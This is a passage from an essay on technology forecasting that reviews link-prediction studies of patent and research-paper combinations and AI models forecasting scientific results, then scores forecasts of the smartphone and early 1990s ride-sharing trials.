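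Fink and Teimouri then tested the idea on words made from letters, recipes made from ingredients and treatments made from drugs. They replaced a group of components with a single new one and calculated whether a random selection of components would make more products. This rarely helped. In the recipes, it helped for 9,839 of about 65 million groups of ingredients. In all three datasets, at least 97 per cent of the groups whose replacement helped were complete products, such as a whole recipe that also appears inside other recipes. None of the datasets contains machines, so the result supports Arthur's account of technology only by analogy.

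In Arthur and Polak's simulation, complex circuits appeared only after simpler ones. Similarly, products two years from now will use some parts that appear next year. Fink and Teimouri suggest that this helps explain why long-term technology forecasts have done poorly.

### Can anyone list the possibilities?

The biologist Stuart Kauffman calls the set of things one step away from what already exists the "adjacent possible". *Beyond Reductionism Twice* (Kauffman 2013) argues that nobody can list the contents of the adjacent possible in advance. Kauffman's example is a screwdriver, which can turn a screw, open a tin of paint, wedge a door open or, tied to a stick, spear a fish. The number of uses is indefinite and, unlike whole numbers, they have no natural order, so Kauffman concludes that no procedure can list them all or search for a new one.

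He applies the argument to evolution, where a part of a cell may turn out to have a new use, and then to the economy. *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere* (2012), which he wrote with Giuseppe Longo and Maël Montévil, adds that the set of objects that could serve a given use is also indefinite and unordered, so nobody can list it either. Each new thing creates new possibilities, so the adjacent possible changes as people explore it.

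The argument is convincing about complete lists of uses, and it fits cases such as GPS, whose makers never imagined pet locators. But its premises don't support the claim that no procedure can search for a new use, because an incomplete search can still find some. A forecaster also doesn't need a complete list, only a ranking that puts the most likely combinations near the top.

Several research teams try to predict which technologies will be combined by using a method called *link prediction*. They fix a list of technologies, draw a network in which a line joins any two that have already appeared together, and predict which pairs will be joined next. This makes the problem finite, and anyone can check the answers later. But the method doesn't predict what the combinations will be used for, which is the main subject of Kauffman's argument. A correct prediction that satellite positioning will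 be combined with electronic payment fits a ride-hailing app, a road toll and a parking meter equally well. Even a perfect list of pairs would therefore fail the product test, one of the four tests of foresight.

### Patent codes as words

In *Anticipating Innovation Using Large Language Models*, Fenoaltea, Santoro and colleagues (2026) use a method called TechToken to predict, from the language of patents, which technologies will be combined for the first time. They expect inventors to begin describing two technologies in similar terms before anyone combines them.

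1. The researchers collected about 1.3 million European patents in English, with the international classification codes that patent offices had given them. They used about 7,200 codes, each standing for a group of related technologies.
2. They added every code to the vocabulary of BERT, a fairly small language model, as if it were a new word. They trained the model on each patent's title, abstract and codes, hiding some of the text for the model to fill in.
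3. The trained model turns each word, and therefore each code, into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. The vector depends on the surrounding text, so a code has a different vector in each patent. Words that people use in similar ways get vectors that point in similar directions.
4. To compare two codes, the researchers measured the similarity between every vector of one and every vector of the other, and averaged the top 1 per cent. They did this because one code can cover very different uses, and two technologies may be close in only one of them.
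5. They calculated the similarities from patents published between 2019 and 2023, for pairs of codes that had never appeared in the same patent. They then checked which pairs appeared together in patents published in 2024, which the model had not seen in training.

Two codes can appear together on one patent by chance, especially if both are common. The researchers therefore compared the number of patents a pair shared with the number expected if codes were assigned at random, and counted only the pairs that exceeded the expected number by the most. In the main test, 1 pair in 20,000 counted as a real new combination.

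The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen real combination ranks above a randomly chosen pair that is not one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. TechToken had an AUC of 0.936, and 0.940 when only 1 in 40,000 pairs counted as real combinations. A version of BERT that others had trained on patents, without treating the codes as words, scored 0.725. Llama 3.1, a language model about 25 times as large, scored 0.856 after training on patents.

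The paper also reports that the signal appears almost 20 years early, because pairs first combined in 2023 were already more similar than random pairs in 2006. But those pairs were chosen with the knowledge that they had been combined. To judge how well similarity predicts combination, a forecaster in 2006 would have needed to know how many equally similar pairs would never be combined.

In a further test, the researchers used similarities from 2006 to 2010 to predict new pairs in later five-year periods. The score was as high for the later periods as for 2011 to 2015, but this test is weaker because the model had trained on patents up to 2023. If the result holds, similar language suggests that two technologies will be combined but gives little indication of when, so a forecaster still has to estimate from the parts when the combination will become feasible.

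### What a score of 0.94 means

Even with a score of 0.94, most predictions would be wrong because real combinations are so rare. Of about 20 million candidate pairs for 2011 to 2015, about 1,000 counted as real new combinations. The researchers do not say how many pairs a forecaster would have to examine to find them, but a simple assumption gives an estimate.

If the similarity scores of the real combinations and those of all the other pairs follow two bell curves with the same spread, an AUC of 0.936 puts their averages about 2.15 standard deviations apart. A cut-off at the average score of the real combinations then catches half of them, or 500, but also flags about 1.6 per cent of the other pairs, which is more than 300,000.

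| Share of real combinations caught | Pairs flagged | Flags that are right | Improvement over chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6,000 | 1 in 60 | 330 times |
| 50% | 314,000 | 1 in 630 | 32 times |
| 90% | 3.8 million | 1 in 4,300 | 5 times |

An expert would need about two and a half years of full-time work to spend one minute on each of the 314,000 pairs. The list of 6,000 is manageable, but it leaves out nine in ten real combinations. Real scores will not follow bell curves exactly, and the first row is the least certain because it depends on the extreme ends of the curves.

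The share of flagged pairs that are correct can depend more on the base rate than on the AUC. In *Predicting the Future of AI with AI*, Krenn, Buffoni and colleagues (2022) extracted about 64,000 concepts from 143,000 papers on artificial intelligence and linked any two that appeared in the same title or abstract. They then tested ten methods for predicting new links up to five years ahead. The best AUC was about 0.93, almost the same as TechToken's, but between 1 and 3 per cent of their candidate pairs became linked. At 2 per cent, the same calculation gives about one correct flag in three, compared with one in 630 for the patents.

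Links between the most connected concepts are also easier to predict and mean less. These concepts include "neural network", but also "real world" and "large scale", and a new link involving one of them is hardly an invention. For pairs that at least three papers later joined, the AUC was above 0.99. Krenn and colleagues describe this as almost deterministic and do not yet know why.

### Larger groups and broader categories

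Fenoaltea and colleagues name two main limits of their method. It handles only pairs, although many inventions combine three or more technologies in ways that the pairs do not reveal. It also cannot detect a new combination of two technologies that share a code.

*Uncovering multi-technology convergence patterns with hypergraphs* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) addresses the first limit by using a *hypergraph*, a network in which one link can join any number of items. A patent with four codes becomes one link instead of six pairs. The researchers divided about 2.4 million American patents into five-year periods and trained a program to predict which new groups of technologies would become common in the next period. The best predictors were which technologies patents cite together and how similar the technologies' descriptions are. The program's AUC was above 0.90.

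The test was much easier than real forecasting, however. For each real new group, the researchers made three false ones by keeping half of its technologies and replacing the others at random, so one candidate in four was correct. Their 634 categories allow about 42 million groups of three alone, but only about 500 to 2,000 new groups of any size appeared in each test period. The study is good evidence that larger groups follow patterns, but it doesn't show that anyone could find the groups that will appear among millions of possible ones.

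Broad categories cause a different problem, because a prediction that two of them will be combined some day is usually right but not very informative. Kwon, Yoon and colleagues (2024), in *Suspense and Surprise in the Book of Technology*, sorted American patents up to 2015 into 438 classes, which allow 95,703 pairs. Almost exactly two-thirds of those pairs had been combined by 2015.

Kwon and colleagues used a simple formula that rates a pair of classes as likely to be combined if both are common and inventors use them in similar contexts. It rated 53,533 of the 63,696 new pairs as likely at some point before they were first combined. But its AUC was only 0.766, and it produced many false alarms, with about 20,000 pairs rated as likely but not yet combined at any one time. Kwon and colleagues say the formula suggests many possible connections but predicts their exact timing poorly.

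### The surprising combinations

The formula rated 16,723 of the new pairs, about a quarter, as unlikely the year before they were first combined. Kwon and colleagues call these surprises, and they include some pairs that had looked likely in earlier years. Surprises were more common in fields such as nanotechnology and artificial intelligence, while the expected pairs often joined mechanical technologies. About half of the new pairs in Thomas Edison's patents were surprises, as were two-thirds of those in Nikola Tesla's. If important inventors tend to make unusual combinations, link prediction may be least accurate for the combinations that forecasters most need to predict.

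Shi and Evans (2023) found stronger evidence for this in *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact*, which analysed about 20 million biomedical papers, 540,000 physics papers and 6.5 million patents. They assumed that researchers combine topics that are already close together and well known, which was enough to distinguish real combinations from random ones with an AUC of 0.95 for patents and 0.98 for biomedicine.

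Nearly half of the biomedical papers that the model had rated as least likely, based on their mix of topics and cited journals, were among the most cited 10 per cent of their year, about five times the rate for a random paper. Many of the surprising successes came from scientists who published a solution in a field far from their own. The effect was smaller for patents, with the most surprising ones twice as likely to be highly cited.

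Kwon and colleagues found the opposite for patents, where surprising pairs attracted fewer citations and had a lower market value than average. The findings may conflict because Kwon and colleagues looked only at the first time two broad classes were combined, whereas Shi and Evans rated all the codes in each patent together. Neither result settles how disruptive surprising combinations are, because citations are a poor measure of disruption.

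Predicting that researchers will link two concepts is also easier than predicting whether the link will matter. In *Forecasting high-impact research topics via machine learning on evolving knowledge graphs*, Gu and Krenn (2024) trained a program to find pairs of concepts in optics and quantum physics that nobody had studied together and that would attract many citations within three years. Its AUC was above 0.9 for most definitions of "many". But among pairs that researchers did go on to study, its AUC for separating those with at least 100 citations from those with five or fewer was only about 0.67. Most of the program's success therefore came from predicting what researchers would study. Gu and Krenn also ranked all 694 million unstudied pairs, and the top one was "renewable energy" and "cancer cell", which they call a very high-risk bet.

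Experienced scientists were not impressed by the program's choices either. Gu and Krenn (2026), in *Generating interesting scientific ideas using knowledge graphs and LLMs*, asked 110 research group leaders at Germany's Max Planck Society to rate how interesting they found 4,451 project ideas, on a scale from 1 to 5. The language model GPT-4 wrote the ideas. Those based on pairs of concepts with a high predicted impact averaged 2.35, compared with 2.45 for random pairs and 2.41 for ideas based only on the titles of the researchers' papers. A dull idea may still succeed, but the predictions did not help to pick out combinations that these scientists found promising.

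### Asking AI models directly

A forecaster could also ask a general AI model, whose training data covers far more technologies than any person has read about. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 4,760 scientific results from January 2024 to March 2026. The main comparison covers results that appeared after each model's training data ended. The questions covered whether a result would appear by a certain date, which of four methods would produce it, how the model itself would achieve it, and when it would appear.

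The models were best at choosing the method. GPT-5.4, from OpenAI, was right 79 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 25 per cent. When it had to propose a method without a list of options, its answers scored only 3.3 out of 10 for agreement with what the scientists did, although graders rated them as fairly feasible. Recognizing the right combination of technologies in a short list is similarly easier than finding it among millions.

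All six models scored close to 50 per cent when predicting whether a result would appear, while always answering "no" would have scored 57 per cent. Part of this failure may be due to the questions, which Wu and colleagues built from results that did appear and altered versions of those results. In one example, GPT-5.4 answered "no" to a very specific claim about opioid drugs because so few claims of that kind come true by a given date. That reasoning about base rates is sound, but this result was in the question set because it had appeared.

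The models also tended to give dates that were too late, with median errors ranging from four months to more than two years. GPT-5.4 expected the opioid result in November 2029, four years after it appeared. All the models also gave too late a date for when an AI system would score 83 per cent on OSWorld-Verified, a test of how well AI systems operate a computer. Claude Opus 4.8 reached that score in May 2026.

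People did better than GPT-4o, an older model, in a small comparison on 100 results in artificial intelligence. Given the same background material, people were right about whether a result would appear 73 per cent of the time, and GPT-4o 52.5 per cent. On the choice of method, the scores were 67 and 40 per cent. The people answered after many of the results were public, and although Wu and colleagues told them to skip any they recognized, some may have half-remembered the answers. GPT-4o was also much weaker than GPT-5.4 on the choice of method in the main test, so the comparison is weak evidence of how people would do against newer models.

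## Smartphones

People thought of the smartphone without a program that ranks pairs of technologies. Bill Gates, who then ran Microsoft, described something close to one in a 1993 speech. In 1994 IBM and the American telephone company BellSouth began selling a mobile phone that was also a handheld computer. Apple released the iPhone in 2007. It was harder to predict when the combination would become good and cheap enough for most people, which companies would sell it, and what it would change.

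The smartphones that spread after 2007 combine at least eight technologies: a low-power processor, flash memory (which keeps data when the power is off), a light battery, a touch screen, a mobile data network, satellite positioning, a camera, and a way to distribute apps written by other companies.

### Forecasts of the parts

The chip industry published the most detailed forecasts. In the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), engineers set out year by year what chips would have to do over the next 15 years. Kahng (2002) reproduces a table from the 2001 edition in which high-performance processors run at 1.7 gigahertz in 2001 and 6.7 gigahertz in 2007. Desktop processors on sale in 2007 ran at about 3 gigahertz, because faster ones had become too hot. The error hardly mattered for phones. The first iPhone's processor ran at about 0.4 gigahertz to save the battery, so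 a forecaster needed to know how much computing a chip could do per unit of energy rather than its top speed.

ITRS's *System Drivers* (2001), a chapter of the same edition, includes a method for estimating product dates from component trends. The engineers rated the circuits that convert radio signals into digital data by their precision and speed per watt, and found that the rating doubled about every three years. They judged this fast enough for mobile phones but not for high-speed video on handheld devices. They wrote that anyone who knows a new product's specifications can estimate when the industry will be able to build it at an acceptable cost. This estimate is the same as the feasibility date, and it requires someone to supply the specifications first. For the smartphone, they came from the market. ITRS's *System Integration* (2015) describes how the engineers redefined their model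 of a portable device around the smartphone, with more features than before.

The roadmap did better on the trade-off between functions and batteries. ITRS's *System Drivers* (2005) projected that the functions of portable devices would double every two years but listed battery life as peaking in 2004. Smartphone owners later charged their phones far more often than owners of simple phones had.

Forecasts of mobile telephony erred in both directions. The ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, collected predictions that the trade press had published in 1991 and 1992. One firm expected 1.9 million Europeans to subscribe to GSM, the new digital mobile standard, by 1995, but more than 7 million had done so by the middle of that year. Mallinson writes in *Long-term forecasting for mobile broadband with HSPA and LTE* that forecasters persistently underestimate the number of subscribers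 and handsets and overestimate prices and revenue per user.

The UMTS Forum (2001), an industry body that promoted third-generation (3G) networks, forecast that 3G services would bring operators $322 billion a year by 2010. The services it listed included Internet access, location services, and picture messages for consumers and businesses. In January 2011, the Forum's *Mobile traffic forecasts 2010-2020 report* described the adoption of picture messages as limited and mobile commerce as "waiting for take-off". The research firm Forrester, in *Europe's Mobile Internet Won't Pay For Costly 3G UMTS Deployments*, instead expected yearly revenue per European subscriber to fall from €490 in 2000 to €419 in 2005. Both expected use of the mobile Internet to grow quickly. A company planning a smartphone needed only that part of the forecasts and could ignore the disagreement over who would profit.

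### The wallet PC

Gates called his device the "wallet PC". In February 1993 he told an audience in Seattle that it would be "a little flat-screen device that has all your authentication credentials", according to The Seattle Times' *Pc In Your Pocket* (1993). It would open doors, pay bills and hold schedules, phone numbers and messages. He gave a fuller account in *The Road Ahead* (1995), written with Nathan Myhrvold and Peter Rinearson. In the extracts in The Marginalian's *The New Swiss Army Knife*, the device would fit in a pocket or purse, send e-mail, play games and show "thousands of easy-to-call-up photos of your kids".

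Elon University's archive of old predictions includes other passages. Gates wrote that some wallet PCs would "bristle with all kinds of gadgets, including cameras". He noted that satellite positioning receivers already cost only a few hundred dollars, and expected many wallet PCs to include one. He compared wallet PC prices to those of cameras, writing that a simple payment card would cost as little as a disposable camera, but "a really sophisticated wallet PC might cost $1,000 or more".

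| What Gates described, 1993 to 1996 | Phones of 2007 to 2010 |
|---|---|
| Pocket size, small colour screen | Yes |
| E-mail, schedules, notes, games, photos, news | Yes |
| Camera | Yes, 2 megapixels on the first iPhone |
| Satellite positioning and colour maps | Yes, though the iPhone had no GPS receiver until 2008 |
| Spoken directions | From about 2009 |
| Spoken questions, such as where to find an open Chinese restaurant | Partly, through voice search |
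| No keyboard, with spoken or handwritten commands | No, people typed on the touch screen |
| Paying in shops with digital money | Rare outside Japan |
| Sending a few dollars to one's son | In Kenya from 2007, by text message |
| Thumbprint or voiceprint to approve payments | Rare until 2013 |
| Panic button, thermometer, heart-rate sensor | No, or only years later |
| Several hundred dollars, or $1,000 and more | $499 or $599 for the first iPhone, with a phone contract |

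Gates's prediction passes the product test even on a strict reading, because he named the use, the size and most of the main parts. Much of it had come true before the iPhone. In 2006 the British website bit-tech compared the wallet PC with an ordinary Sony Ericsson phone and found that the phone already had a camera, e-mail, maps, games and an address book. Cinemas in Michigan accepted tickets on phone screens, and a Finnish company had built a system for paying bus fares by phone.

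Digital money was the main feature that came late. Gates had explained why in 1993, when he said the vision "really requires critical mass" and that one person with a wallet PC would achieve nothing. A phone maker can add a camera by itself, but payment by phone also needs shops and banks to change their equipment, and forecasts of the phone's parts don't cover those changes.

Gates did misjudge which existing product would absorb the others. In the 1993 speech he listed cellular telephones among the "endangered devices" that the new machines would replace. Instead, the mobile phone took over the functions of the wallet, the camera and the pocket computer. A forecaster who followed Gates would have watched the computer makers rather than the phone makers.

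Gates also made predictions that are less famous now. According to a newspaper report preserved by Elon University, he told the Comdex trade show in November 1994 that paperless wallets, art on flat wall screens and cars for face-to-face teleconferencing would all be commonplace within ten years. The book describes readers watching over the network as a florist arranges their flowers. The Marginalian's 2012 article, whose title says that Gates "Predicts the iPhone in 1995", quotes only the successful predictions.

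### Devices that came too early

IBM and BellSouth's Simon phone went on sale in August 1994. It had a touch screen with a stylus, a calendar, a notepad, e-mail and fax, and owners could add programs on memory cards. Connelly (2014), of the Science Museum in London, writes that it weighed half a kilogram, cost $899 and sold about 50,000 units before the companies withdrew it after six months. She puts the battery life at one hour of calls, but the Computer History Museum's *IBM/BellSouth Simon Personal Communicator* puts it at under 30 minutes. Phones at the time could hardly connect to the Internet, which is why the Simon sent faxes.

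One professional reviewer used the finished combination and did not recognize it as a new category of product. In *This company invented the first smartphone*, McCracken (2024) recalls his October 1994 review of the Simon for the trade paper *InfoWorld*. He called the phone "unique" but wrote mostly about its faults, such as waits of up to ten seconds and a keyboard that worked only when the user turned the phone on its side. He now wishes he had seen that it was the first of a kind of product that would matter more than the PC.

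Engineers from Apple's Macintosh team founded General Magic in 1990 with a broader vision. They wanted to sell small devices that people would "carry with them everywhere" to communicate and find information, according to IEEE Spectrum's *In 1989, General Magic Saw the Future of Smartphones*. The company's software ran on Motorola's Envoy, which came out in 1994 at $1,500 and weighed 0.77 kilograms. The Envoy's radio modem carried 4,800 bits per second over a network with patchy coverage, and data fees could reach $400 a month. Receiving a 100-kilobyte photograph at that speed would take almost three minutes. The mobile networks that bit-tech described in 2006 were 80 times faster and would have delivered it in about two seconds.

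Microsoft's first attempt at an operating system for handheld computers never went on sale. Pen-Based Computing's *A Day in the Life of Microsoft’s Winpad* (1995) reported that the company had delayed it because manufacturers could not build a machine for the target price of $500. The software did not fit into one megabyte of memory, and a more expensive machine would have cost nearly as much as a cheap notebook computer. Gates broadly confirmed this in a February 1996 newspaper column, which Tilley reprints in *The origins of the Handheld PC*: "the hardware wasn't cheap enough and the software wasn't powerful enough."

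The weakest part differed from device to device. For the Envoy it was the data network and its price, for Microsoft's machine it was memory, and for the Simon it was the battery, price and data connection. A 1994 component forecast could have shown that all of these would improve, but it would probably have left out the web. General Magic also overlooked the web while building its devices around closed networks. Gates and his co-authors nearly missed it too. Rinearson told GeekWire (2025) that the word "internet" appeared only a couple of times in the first edition of *The Road Ahead*, and they rewrote the book within a year.

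### The date

At Comdex in 1994, Gates expected paperless wallets to be commonplace in ten years. In September 1995, according to a report in Elon University's archive, he said that Microsoft would work with a computer maker over the next year on a wallet-sized PC with good wireless communication, costing under $500. In the 1996 column, also published as *Pcs May Be The Wallets Of The Future*, he expected the wallet PC to be popular "by early next decade". He also predicted a big market "for wallet PCs, or their precursors" in less than five years.

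All of these dates were too early. Companies sold 139 million smartphones in 2008, about one in nine of all phones sold, according to IT World Canada. Smartphones first outsold simpler phones in 2013 (Gartner, 2014). Fye and colleagues' rule allows a forecast to miss by 30 per cent of its horizon, so a prediction made in 1994 for 2004 had to come true between 2001 and 2007. If "commonplace" means half of all phones sold, Gates was nine years early on a ten-year forecast. Tilley counts the 1996 prediction of a big market as a success, because Microsoft's Pocket PC organizers were well established by 2001. The words "or their precursors" allow that reading, but it was still years before many people carried such a product in place of a wallet.

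Commentators took the delay as a sign that Gates was wrong about the product too. Fifteen months before the iPhone went on sale, Techdirt's *Bill Gates Working Hard To Prove His Own Prediction Was Correct* (2006) suggested that he was promoting the idea to prove himself right, not because people wanted it.

The main obstacle to working out a better date from the parts was not knowing when they would be good and cheap enough for the market to take off. Gates had the component trends and better information about costs than almost anyone. Yet he wrote in his 1996 column that he didn't know "exactly what threshold of features and price" would make the market take off, though he was sure the industry would cross it.

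Forecasters cannot tell from a trend in the cost of computing alone whether companies will sell the same device for less or a better one for the same price. The first iPhones cost $499 and $599 (Gruber, 2007). Gates's target of under $500 was about right, since $499 in 2007 bought about as much as $370 had in 1995. Phone makers used those twelve years of progress to make the device do more for that money, and they continued to do so. In 2004 Gates predicted that hardware would be almost free in ten years, according to InternetNews' *2014*, but Apple's new phone in 2014 cost $649 without a contract.

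### Who would sell them

The heads of rival companies had good reason to study the iPhone closely after Apple announced it in January 2007. Jim Balsillie, co-chief executive of BlackBerry's maker, said that calling it a "sea-change" for his company would be overstating it, according to Fortune (2017). BlackBerry's share of the smartphone market fell from about a fifth in 2009 to 5 per cent in 2012 and 0.2 per cent at the end of 2015. A columnist at *Computerworld* thought the iPhone might become "Apple's next Newton", a reference to a handheld computer that had failed in the 1990s. But an investment analyst advised clients to buy Apple shares because of the sales growth expected by 2009.

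Steve Ballmer, Microsoft's chief executive, made the best-known forecast in April 2007. Fortune (2008) quotes him as saying that the iPhone had "no chance" of gaining significant market share, and that Apple might get 2 or 3 per cent of the 1.3 billion phones sold each year, or 26 to 39 million phones. Apple sold fewer than that at first, with 11 million iPhones in 2008 and 25 million in 2009. But the forecast was much too low for later years. Apple's share of all phones reached 7.5 per cent in 2012, and it sold 226 million iPhones in 2015. People probably remember only the words "no chance" because Ballmer gave no date, which also makes the forecast hard to score.

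Market researchers did give dates and numbers. The table compares three of their forecasts of smartphone market share with the outcomes. Gartner, a research firm, made the first two, which appeared in IT World Canada's *Symbian, Android to lead smart phone OS race in ’12* and The Christian Science Monitor's *Android OS growing in leaps and bounds*, respectively. Its competitor IDC made the third, in a table that the blogger kurtsh (2011) copied. Symbian was the operating system on Nokia's smartphones, and Android is Google's. The outcomes are Gartner's counts, from Gartner (2016), the 2014 release and a report in TechCentral, and some cover only the last quarter of the year.

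| Forecast | For | Symbian: forecast / actual | Android: forecast / actual | iPhone: forecast / actual | Windows: forecast / actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner, October 2009 | 2012 | 37% / 1% | 18% / 66% | 14% / 19% | 9% / 3% |
| Gartner, September 2010 | 2014 | 30% / under 1% | 30% / 76% | 15% / 15% | not given |
| IDC, March 2011 | 2015 | 0% / under 1% | 45% / 81% | 15% / 16% | 21% / 1% |

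The two later forecasts of the iPhone's share were almost exactly right. The Android forecasts were far too low each time, even though the forecasters raised them every year and correctly put Android among the leaders. Gartner also expected companies to sell 525 million smartphones in 2012, but they sold 680 million, which fits Mallinson's pattern of underestimated volumes.

IDC's Windows figure shows how such an error can arise. Nokia had just agreed to replace Symbian with Microsoft's software, and IDC expected Windows to benefit from Nokia's "support, scope, and breadth", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Smartphone market up 55% in 2011* (2011). IDC gave Symbian 20.9 per cent of the market in 2011 and Windows the same share in 2015, in effect assuming that Nokia's customers would stay whatever software its phones ran. They left, and by June 2012 IDC was describing a market that depended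 increasingly on software and apps, as SAP (2012) reports. App developers prefer the system with the most users, and buyers prefer the system with the most apps, so a small lead tends to grow. Forecasts that extend existing market shares will miss this effect, and roadmaps for chips or batteries do not help to predict it.

### Why Microsoft did not lead

Microsoft started early, launching Windows CE, an operating system for handheld computers, in November 1996. Its phone software outsold the iPhone until the third quarter of 2008, according to Fortune (2008), but by the end of 2015 its share of the smartphone market was 1.1 per cent.

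GeekWire argues that the name "wallet PC" reflected Microsoft's mistake of trying to shrink the PC when it needed to invent a new kind of device. Microsoft's own announcements support this. In the one for the 1996 launch, Gates presented it as part of a strategy to bring "the popularity and ease of use of Windows" to new devices. According to Ubergizmo (2012), engineers told *Vanity Fair* that Gates rejected an electronic book reader in 1998 because its interface did not look like Windows. This account is second-hand and comes from people whose project he cancelled, but it fits Christensen's finding that established disk-drive makers did worse when the architecture changed.

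Ballmer gave a different explanation in a 2016 interview, saying that he and Gates had disagreed fundamentally about whether Microsoft should make hardware and that the dispute came to a head over phones (MacRumors, 2016). Microsoft preferred to license software to many manufacturers, and in 2007 Ballmer said he would rather have it on 60, 70 or 80 per cent of phones than have Apple's few per cent. But this strategy can't explain Microsoft's failure on its own, because it won the largest share for Google, whose Android system was on 81 per cent of the smartphones sold at the end of 2015. Google gave Android to manufacturers free, while Microsoft charged for its system.

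General Magic had no PC business to protect, but it also failed, because it started before the data network was ready. Its people did better. Tony Fadell, for example, went on to invent the iPod and help invent the iPhone at Apple. Seeing the product early seems to have helped engineers who could take the idea to another company more than it helped the companies that first funded it.

### The phone as a platform

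The smartphone's largest effect was to let other companies build products on it. Apple did not plan this at first. Steve Jobs, its chief executive, told *The New York Times* in 2007 that phones had to be dependable and would not be if people could install whatever programs they liked, according to a user's quotation in a forum thread started by Booth. Apple opened its App Store in July 2008, a year after the phone went on sale. Gates had come closer to predicting this in September 1995, when he spoke of storing "the applications that you download from the network" on computers of every size, including the wallet PC.

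The app store made the smartphone a component of other products. A company with an idea that needed positioning, a camera, a map, a data connection and a screen no longer had to sell people a device that contained them. It could write an app for a phone they already owned, as the founders of ride-hailing companies did. A service that depends on strangers having the same equipment works badly when one in nine new phones is a smartphone and much better when most are. Many later products therefore became practical when enough people owned smartphones, rather than when the phones reached a certain level of performance.

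Gates and his co-authors foresaw some of the effects on individual owners. He worried that a thief could force someone to hand over a device full of private messages, and in 1996 he proposed that the authorities send a signal to disable a stolen one. Apple introduced a similar function in 2009. Discussing the effects on society, Rinearson told GeekWire that they had written about how great it would be when anyone could reach an audience, but "I don't think we thought enough about how that might be corrosive". Frank Rich was less optimistic in his December 1995 review for *The New York Times*, writing that Gates raised the dangers to privacy, jobs and social unity and then left everyone else to deal with them. Neither Gates nor Rich described new industries that would operate through the phone.

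### Score on the four tests

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Parts | Mostly passed. Engineers and analysts expected the main parts to improve, but often got the amounts wrong, and several planners overlooked the web. |
| Product | Passed. By 1995 Gates had named the use, the size, the price range and most of the parts. |
| Date | Failed. Gates was up to nine years early, and he said himself that he did not know the threshold. |
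| Effects | Mostly failed. Gates foresaw risks to privacy and theft. Forecasters misjudged which companies would win, and even Apple at first rejected the outside apps that made the phone a platform. |

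## Ride-hailing

A ride-hailing app lets a passenger summon a car to a chosen spot, watch it approach on a map and pay without cash. Companies such as Uber and Lyft run the apps and keep a share of each fare, and most drivers use their own cars. The apps depend on smartphones, but by the early 1990s transport planners had already designed much of the service around ordinary telephones. Public agencies then tested parts of it in four places on the American West Coast, and hardly anyone used it.

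### Parataxis

The fullest early proposal came from Robert Behnke, a transport consultant in Oregon. *California Smart Traveler System* (Behnke, 1992), a report for the US Federal Transit Administration, proposed that people already driving to work should pick up passengers for single trips for a small fare. He called these cars "parataxis". Niles and Toliver, who helped oversee the programme behind one of the later tests, trace his idea to work in Honolulu in the mid-1980s.

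A passenger would ring a computer from a push-button telephone and key in an account number, a secret code and a letter for a regular journey, such as W for home to work. The computer would find a driver and give the passenger the details. It would then calculate the fare, add it to the passenger's monthly bill and credit it to the driver, so no cash changed hands in the car. Before each match it would check whether either person was wanted by the police. Taxi firms under contract would cover the trips that no commuter could take, up to 5 per cent of the total.

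Behnke set the fare with two surveys. One had asked American commuters how much extra income would interest them in carrying passengers. The other had asked commuters in the suburbs of Honolulu whether they would use a door-to-door service at various prices. If f is the fare in dollars per mile, at 1991 prices, the surveys gave him two lines:

per cent of drivers very interested in giving rides = 12 + 110f

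per cent of commuters who would take rides = 54 − 106f

The lines cross at about 19 cents a mile, where both are about 33 per cent. Behnke rounded this to 20 cents and 30 per cent, and then assumed more cautiously that parataxis would eventually get at least 20 per cent of commuters to stop driving alone. Even that figure assumed that people would do what they had told a survey they might do, and that willing drivers and passengers would be travelling the same way at the same time.

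He forecast the parts well. He expected pocket-sized wireless phones at attractive prices "within the decade", and explained that they would let the computer send requests to drivers already on the road. He also imagined a passenger choosing a restaurant by touching a map on a screen, though he had in mind a home terminal rather than a phone.

There was also evidence that people wanted door-to-door rides. Behnke (1993), in *German "Smart-Bus" Systems*, reprinted a newspaper report on a "dial-a-ride" service in Santa Clara County, California, in the mid-1970s. Any of the county's 1.2 million residents could telephone for a minibus, and a computer helped find the nearest one. The fare was 25 cents. The county abolished the service in less than six months because it attracted too many riders and would have needed more than twice as many buses and double the budget. Taxpayers paid about $10 a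 trip in 1992 prices. Behnke's parataxis were meant to provide the same convenience without that cost, because commuters were already driving those journeys.

### Four trials

Three accounts together cover the trials: the Federal Transit Administration's *Assessment of the Seattle Smart Traveler*, *Bellevue Smart Traveler* (Haselkorn, Spryidakis and colleagues, 1995) and a later review, *Ridesharing in North America* (Chan and Shaheen, 2012).

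| Place and date | How people arranged a ride | Use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bellevue, near Seattle, 1993–94 | Telephone and pager | 53 registered users, 509 rides offered | 6 logged matches |
| Los Angeles, 1994 | Automated telephone service | 34 users a week | Nobody recorded the matches; cost of $110 a call |
| Sacramento, 1994–95 | Telephone operators | 360 registered drivers, 10 to 15 requests | No successful matches |
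| Seattle, 1996–97 | Website and e-mail | About 400 registered users, 700 requests | 150 matches, with at least 41 people sharing rides |

The Bellevue figure is a minimum, because logging a match was optional. The cost per call in Los Angeles depends on how long the system would have lasted. Chan and Shaheen give $110 for a one-year programme. Giuliano, Hall and Golob (1995), who evaluated the trial in *Los Angeles Smart Traveler Field Operational Test Evaluation*, estimated $27 over a five-year life, and just under $3 without setup costs. Almost all the expense was therefore fixed, so more callers would have made each call much cheaper.

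Some of the trouble came from missing technology. Bellevue's pagers showed only a couple of offers at a time and could not send messages, so a passenger who saw a suitable ride had to find a telephone and ring the driver. Seattle's users received a list of names and had to write to or ring each one. None of the systems could track a car's location. Seattle's evaluators also thought the trial came slightly too early to benefit from the boom in Internet use.

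Planners knew that better component technologies were coming. From 1994 the federal agency and the city of Ontario, California, worked on ATHENA, a system that would use mobile phones, pocket computers and digital maps to record users and their trips. The city's council changed, and the project ended before anyone could try the system. In Bellevue, Haselkorn and colleagues described their trial as primarily a social experiment. They were sure that once researchers understood when people would share cars, "the communication technology will be available to implement the solution".

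### Too few users

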